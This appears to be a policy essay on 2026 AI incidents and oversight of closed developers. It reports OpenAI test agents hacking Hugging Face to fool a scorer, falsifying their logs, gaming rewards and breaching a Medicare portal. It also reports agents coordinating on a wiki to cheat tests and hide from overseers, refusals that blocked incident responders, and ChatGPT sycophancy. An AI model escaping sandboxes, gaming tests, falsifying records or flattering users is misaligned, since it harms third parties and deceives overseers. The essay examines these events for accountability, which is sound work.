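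The attack did limited damage partly because the agents had such a trivial goal. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended method.

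OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. Some others refused to take part. The prototype had evidently learned something about acceptable behaviour, but not firmly enough to keep to it when given an impossible task and pressured by other agents.

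Its training may have made this worse. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for files and weaknesses they were not supposed to use, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent that had to recreate a program broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high score. Restricting who can use a model does not prevent its developer from accidentally teaching it this kind of behaviour.

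The outside investigation is useful but incomplete. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in small ways in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the later attack on its own network and the company's investigation. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue in June. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

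It is also unclear whether anyone will face legal consequences. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against hacking, and said the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A conviction would be difficult if prosecutors had to prove that a person intended the break-in, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August as part of an investigation.

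### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

OpenAI's agents worked with reduced safeguards, while the safeguards on other companies' models hindered the people investigating the attack. Hugging Face needed to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done to its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it first tried leading models through commercial services. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

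Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With AI's help, it completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. The company later identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026).

The episode serves Hugging Face's interests, because its business depends on open models. But the company wrote in its disclosure that what happened is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which makes the complaint more credible. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, it is hard to tell from a request alone whether someone means harm.

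Providers can avoid this by vetting security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users after the attack. That will help next time, but a company that first applies for access during a break-in may wait for approval while the attackers keep working, and these agents did most of their damage over a weekend.

Using an open model also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence on Hugging Face's own computers, a benefit that vetting doesn't provide. Had it used OpenAI's service, it would have sent this evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it, though neither company knew that yet. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before they need it.

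Hugging Face was better placed than most victims to do this. It has plenty of expertise in running open models, and GLM-5.2 had come out only a month earlier. A hospital or a small business would probably have to hire a security firm already running such a model. Hugging Face evidently contained the attack despite the refusals, but they could do more harm to a victim with no alternative.

### How long the public waited

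Over the following two months, the public learned about other incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | How the public first heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | From Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | From the Australian government on 24 September |
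| German wiki | Over about two months, including part of June | Disputed | From Reuters in early September |

In the Medicare incident, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was doing ordinary research on medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files, as Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) also reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

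The public heard about this 14 weeks later. OpenAI had no record of the breach for about the first eight weeks, until its security team found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company took four more weeks to tell the responsible Australian agency, and did so by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The government was responsible for the remaining two weeks of delay. Its staff read the email the next day, but the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days.

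*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported the government's anger at the delay. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. When OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks and had not yet told Australia.

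In the wiki incident, agents turned a nearly dormant German programming site into a message board, where they exchanged advice on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding their behaviour from people. Nolan cites the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

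This did far less harm than breaking into a company's servers, but OpenAI's silence was more troubling. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

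OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about any of these cases. The Hugging Face breach became public within days because Hugging Face had noticed it, could investigate it and chose to announce it. Australia had not noticed the intrusion into its portal, so disclosure depended on when OpenAI found it and decided to send an email. No American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents, so the public must rely on a developer's willingness to report its own failures.

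According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

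### What keeping the prototype closed achieved

Supporters of closed models can point out that OpenAI still controlled the prototype's weights, so it could shut the model down. By 23 July it had locked away the weights and stopped work involving that family of models, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. It also paused some training of its newest models while it improved security. If the prototype's weights had been public, people who wanted to break into companies could have used the same abilities, and they would have chosen more valuable targets than a scoring program.

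That is a substantial benefit, though it may not last long. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, as the British estimate, one comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol could appear around the end of 2026. A small gang might still not be able to repeat the attack with it, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and allowed some of them far more computing power than its customers can buy.

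The breach is not an argument for publishing weights either, because whether a model will eventually be open or closed makes little difference to what it does during testing. A developer that intends to publish a model also has to test it first, and its agents could escape in the same way. Z.ai, for example, tested GLM-5.3's hacking skills before releasing it.

Keeping the prototype closed therefore prevented other people from using it for further attacks, but did nothing to prevent this one. To prevent it, OpenAI needed a more secure sandbox, monitors on its internal tests, and training that rewarded agents for stopping when a task was impossible. It has since begun work on all of these. It also needed people willing to interrupt a test. Only OpenAI's staff could see the alert of 27 June, so when they decided to let the agents continue, nobody outside the company could object.

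## The ChatGPT lawsuits: harm to ordinary users

The Hugging Face breach hurt a company that had no part in OpenAI's tests. In a growing number of lawsuits, plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of harming its own customers. Most of these customers had ordinary accounts on ChatGPT, a closed product, and meant no harm to anyone else.

### What the plaintiffs allege

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits. All nine states rely heavily on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse the company of making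 ChatGPT flattering and humanlike so that people would depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

Private plaintiffs have filed dozens more suits. The best known concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

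Other suits concern delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, and another that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A Californian with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusion and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that seven suits filed in November 2025 claim ChatGPT harmed even people with no earlier mental health problems.

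The allegations about medical advice include another death. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely take the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that bad advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

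Florida also blames ChatGPT for helping violent people. It alleges that the chatbot answered questions about guns, publicity and crowds from a student who then killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in 2025. This case differs from the others because the user meant to hurt people. Monitoring and account bans exist to address this kind of misuse.

These are all one side's allegations. Florida claimed first-hand knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and alleged everything else "upon information and belief". The chat logs in the complaints are disturbing, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the extracts, and a log cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

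### OpenAI's defence, and where the cases stand

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls, reminders to take a break and, since August 2026, a version for teenagers. In its reply to Florida, quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), the company described a tool that estimates users' ages and gives them the more protective version when the estimate is uncertain. Florida alleges that the free version does not verify anyone's age, which could be true even if OpenAI's description is accurate, because the tool only estimates age.

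Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states' allegations may all predate ChatGPT's version for teenagers. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media tested that version and said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

OpenAI also disputes responsibility in court. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before using it, and that he had broken the terms of use. OpenAI called this misuse, a word that usually describes what criminals and spies do. Applying it to a suicidal teenager makes a failure to protect a customer look like a failure to keep out an attacker. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone,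 according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The decisions reported so far do not settle who was at fault:

- In February 2026 a California judge granted a request to coordinate 12 private suits in San Francisco, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). In eight of these cases, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five plaintiffs claim wrongful death, for people aged 16 to 48. Lawyers expect four more suits, filed in October, to join.
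- In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit by Soelberg's estate. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) quotes the judge's doubt that the state cases would resolve it, partly because the risks OpenAI knew about may differ between suicide and harm to others.
- In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that its motion combines harm to children with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving agents.
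- The eight states' suits were only weeks old in November. Filing separately lets each state put its case to a local jury, as Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, points out.

### Evidence beyond the complaints

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups may overlap. OpenAI had reported more than 800 million weekly users that month, so the first two figures come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

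These numbers measure distress among users rather than harm done by the product. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many such users. Some may have found the chatbot helpful. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method could change the estimates a lot.

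According to the same publication, OpenAI's automated grading found that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another about what counted as a good response only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI also chose the test and graded its own model, but the size of the improvement suggests that the earlier version had been failing in ways the company could fix.

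*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is the best-known experiment on emotional effects. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot.

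The Florida Attorney General cites this last result as evidence of harm. It is weaker evidence than the word "randomised" suggests, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to chat, and lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. It excluded children, and participants averaged only about five minutes' use a day, so it provides little evidence about a teenager who talks to ChatGPT for hours over several months.

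A later study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence on flattery. It tested 11 models, some closed and some open-weight, and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. The researchers assigned the flattery at random, so it probably caused the difference, although the experiments dealt with personal conflicts, which are very different from psychotic episodes.

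*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomised study that Florida cites, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three models, tested on their own, named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People using the models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details or misread the answers. Two of the models had downloadable weights and the third was OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, so this failure had little to do with whether a model was open or closed. All three are now old, and newer models may guide people better.

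Some of the other evidence in Florida's complaint is less informative about ChatGPT than it may appear. In one study, researchers posed as distressed teenagers and found that chatbots supported a depressed girl's idea of staying in her room for a month 90 per cent of the time, but this figure covers a group of chatbots that included ChatGPT. Research on teenage addiction relied on online posts by users of companion chatbots about themselves, and people who feel addicted are more likely to write such posts.

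The evidence supports the claims that chatbots can reinforce bad ideas and that many vulnerable people talk to them. It does not yet show how many people ChatGPT has seriously harmed, or whether it caused any particular death.

### Customers who pass every check

Controlling access protects the public by separating people who mean harm from everyone else. A lonely teenager or a man who believes his mother is spying on him would pass any check for criminal or terrorist links, and filters for hacking or virology would not flag their conversations. Removing every spy and extortionist from ChatGPT would not reduce the risk to these users.

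Age restrictions could help some of them. A provider can keep children out or give them a different product, and Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe one. But only two of the five people named in the wrongful death claims above were under 18. A provider could hardly exclude adults in distress without screening every user's mental health, and some of the people it turned away might have nobody else to talk to.

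On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at the first mention of suicide but give an answer that broke the rules after many more messages. A subscription business also wants customers who come back every night. That does not prove the states' allegation that OpenAI set out to make people dependent. But if users prefer a model that flatters them, as Cheng and colleagues found, a company that makes its product more popular may unintentionally make it more harmful.

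### What a closed provider can still do

This happened with ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they said, including bad plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later and restored the previous version for everyone within about a day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, attributed the problem to several training changes that had each looked useful on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

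Users who preferred the flattering version could not keep a copy, which published weights would have allowed. But a provider does not always want to withdraw a model. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so that version cannot have contributed to his death, and when OpenAI withdrew it, an earlier GPT-4o stayed in service. The coordinated California suits arise from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

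A closed provider also keeps records and can be taken to court. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. In April 2026, within days of her lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers copies of his conversations. Her lawyer said that OpenAI had refused to act for months, while OpenAI said it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation. If he had been using a model on his own computer, a judge could not have ordered a company to cut off his access.

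The threat of lawsuits can also push companies to protect users. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, after claims by nearly every state. Someone harmed by a private copy of an open-weight model may have nobody comparable to sue, since the publisher may never have known that the user existed and somebody else may have altered the model. People who use an open model through an app or a hosting company could sue that business instead. The 42 attorneys general who demanded better safeguards in December 2025 also wrote to smaller firms such as Character.ai and Replika, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

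Keeping records of conversations puts users' privacy at risk. The conversations that help a court are also some of the most private things a person writes, and several states are suing OpenAI partly for collecting too much data about children. Somebody who discusses an illness with a model running on a home computer does not have to trust a company with that conversation.

### Is this AI safety?

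Some people would reasonably argue that these cases belong under consumer protection, with faulty cars and misleading advertisements, and that "AI safety" should refer to catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or loss of human control. Courts can compare a chatbot's design with a safer alternative and award damages to a family, but nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic. The two kinds of harm also require different expertise, since a child psychiatrist is unlikely to know whether a laboratory's network is secure. And if every harm counts as a safety problem, a company can respond to concerns about biological weapons by pointing to its parental controls.

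Accepting this, though, also narrows the case for closed models. A developer that keeps its weights private "for safety" would be claiming only to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse, and could not cite that precaution to reassure parents that the product is good for their children. OpenAI defines safety more broadly, as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", in a passage that Florida quotes against the company. By that definition, the harms alleged in the lawsuits are safety failures if they happened.

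Some consumer-law claims now also cover how AI companies test and control their models. Arizona claims, among other things, that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure the environments in which it tests its agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. In November, four nonprofits used California's unfair competition law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents that had acted outside human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Consumer law is an odd way to address these risks, but state prosecutors and charities can already use it.

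The two kinds of harm can also have a similar technical cause. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by rewarding answers that users liked, which led it to flatter them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its research agents had also sometimes been rewarded for cheating. In both cases, training encouraged behaviour that the company did not want, and its tests did not catch the problem in time. Even a regulator who worries only about catastrophes has good reason to study the April 2025 update, because OpenAI missed a fault that its own customers noticed within days.

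## METR's review of Anthropic: who can check a closed developer

When GPT-4o began to flatter users, they noticed because it happened in their own conversations. They can't see what a company's models do inside the company, how its staff train them, or how closely anyone watches them. With a closed model, the public has to take the developer's word on these matters or rely on outsiders the developer lets in. Anthropic has let in METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The series of reviews began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for that review.

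### The review of October 2026

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers misaligned models, AI that automates research, and biological and chemical weapons. The argument about misalignment has eight parts, but it rests mainly on Anthropic's claims that its models are probably not able to do much harm without anyone noticing, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it is wrong.

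In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the change reflected greater uncertainty rather than new evidence.

On 20 October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July, but only as their best guess. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

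This is less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, a stronger one may not be. The review covered the models Anthropic had in July, so its conclusion doesn't cover Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they described as "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company partly by having software search the records afterwards. The internal version contained examples, withheld from the public one, that led METR to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

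Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But METR saw them only because Anthropic's staff had included them in the internal report. If the staff had missed or omitted a failure, METR could not have known.

Anthropic gave a copy of its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to far more material than METR had. The model could search internal messages, documents and code, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that Claude began it by acknowledging a conflict of interest. Mythos 5 was one of the main models whose risk the report assessed, so its review can't replace an independent one.

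### What different kinds of access can show

An examiner who can only use the product is in a very different position from one who can read the company's records.

| Access | What an examiner can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How the product treats customers, and how easily people get past its safeguards | What the model can do without its filters |
| Use without safeguards | Much of what the model can do | What it does at work inside the company |
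| Internal records | What models have done, how staff trained them, and how staff responded to warnings | Anything that nobody recorded |
| The weights | How further training changes the model, and what happens inside it as it works | How the company behaved |

FAR.AI needed only ordinary use of the models to compare how well four companies' safeguards worked, but the British and American government testers had to have the filters switched off to measure how well the leading closed models could hack.

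Even then, a test may establish only a lower limit on what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and the tasks were too easy to establish that limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

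Examiners with access to a developer's internal records can answer questions that they could not answer by testing the finished product. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally might escape their developers' control. In a separate review in March, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report, along with answers to its questions. This is better than reading only the public version, but an examiner in this position still depends on the company to choose which passages to share.

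Anthropic's own search for rogue behaviour shows that a selection of records can leave out serious cases. In the summer it had AI agents search about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and they found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering records to share with METR discovered a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR didn't find the fourth case, but Anthropic might not have found it either if it hadn't been preparing records for an outside examiner.

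Access to the weights lets an examiner try to bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The examiner can also study the model's internal activity for signs that its answers are misleading. The developer can run these experiments for the examiner on its own computers, which avoids creating another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

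### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Anyone with suitable hardware can study an open-weight model in this way without asking permission. Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result, published the finding that GLM-5.3's refusals were easy to defeat, and Z.ai had no right to redact any of it. Sceptics could download the same weights and repeat the test. Researchers can't repeat a test on a closed model once the provider has changed or withdrawn it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

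This is a real advantage that the reviews of Anthropic lack. But it is hard to tell from a model's weights how it was made. Anthropic accused Zhipu of training on Claude's answers, and White House officials made a similar accusation against Moonshot. Both Chinese companies have published weights, but the accusations still depend largely on other evidence, including Anthropic's customer records. Casper and colleagues found that developers of open models don't necessarily publish much about their safety work either.

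Publishing weights also reveals almost nothing about what happened before release. If Z.ai's agents had escaped during testing and its staff had ignored the alarm, nobody could discover this by examining GLM-5.3.

If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5, outsiders could have checked its claims about the model's abilities and looked for signs of misalignment. But the withheld examples changed METR's mind about Anthropic's monitoring, which outsiders can check only by seeing how the company works.

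### Deep access without public release

A developer can allow outside review without publishing its models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It would instead show this information to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions.

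Сизов (2026) lists the terms of METR's review in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

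Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't always conflict with scrutiny. Anthropic can keep its weights private and still let experts see far more than they could learn from an open model. But people without that access still can't check the evidence Anthropic keeps secret.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader scope than the categories in its October announcement.

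Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern if faster development is dangerous, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. The redactions prevented other experts from examining this evidence, which they might have interpreted differently.

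Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, had argued against relying on private judgement in this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other AI companies could then copy safety methods that work, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster AI development than the companies' employees do, could join the discussion. The public could also tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, which is almost impossible when evaluators publish only their verdicts.

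Cotra also doubts that evaluators should spend most of their effort verifying companies' claims, because those claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so METR has to help invent the rules that a financial auditor would already have. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible, and notes that METR did not publish the prompts it used in the Hugging Face investigation. But even allowing for some secrecy, the November assessment left readers to take a great deal on trust.

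### The dismissals at OpenAI

Examiners also depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was.

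The researchers replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

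On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said its policies on handling sensitive information were clear, and that an investigation had found the three had broken them.

The public can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company that holds dangerous technology must be able to fire people who leak its secrets, and an employee may break a reasonable rule with good intentions. It could also be true both that the three broke OpenAI's rules and that the rules gave METR too little information. OpenAI had already set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded how the company handled the warnings before the attack.

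The case may make other employees more cautious, whoever is right. The researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If Korbak's account is accurate, someone whose job included talking to METR could not find out what he had done wrong, so his colleagues would hardly know what they could safely tell an examiner. Anthropic's encouragement to its staff is better than that, but an employee would probably want more before telling METR something embarrassing.

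### Who pays, and who sets the terms

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. But there is no settled way to pay for their work. METR, a nonprofit, seeks donations. The consulting company Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the leading developers.

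Not charging a fee doesn't make an evaluator independent either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also objects that METR has too few staff and gets free use of companies' models.

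METR's record is better than this suggests. It has repeatedly published findings awkward for Anthropic, and it disclosed the ties that Gyges cites. But Gyges has a strong point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In September, Anthropic signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives METR none of a bank regulator's powers.

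The terms of a review can also affect its content. For the October review on misalignment, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It did neither, and METR reported that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter METR's conclusions. Still, an evaluator who knows that a company can block a review may soften their criticism, and the public sees only the reviews that the company doesn't block. Anthropic therefore made a significant concession when it gave up the veto in the new arrangement.

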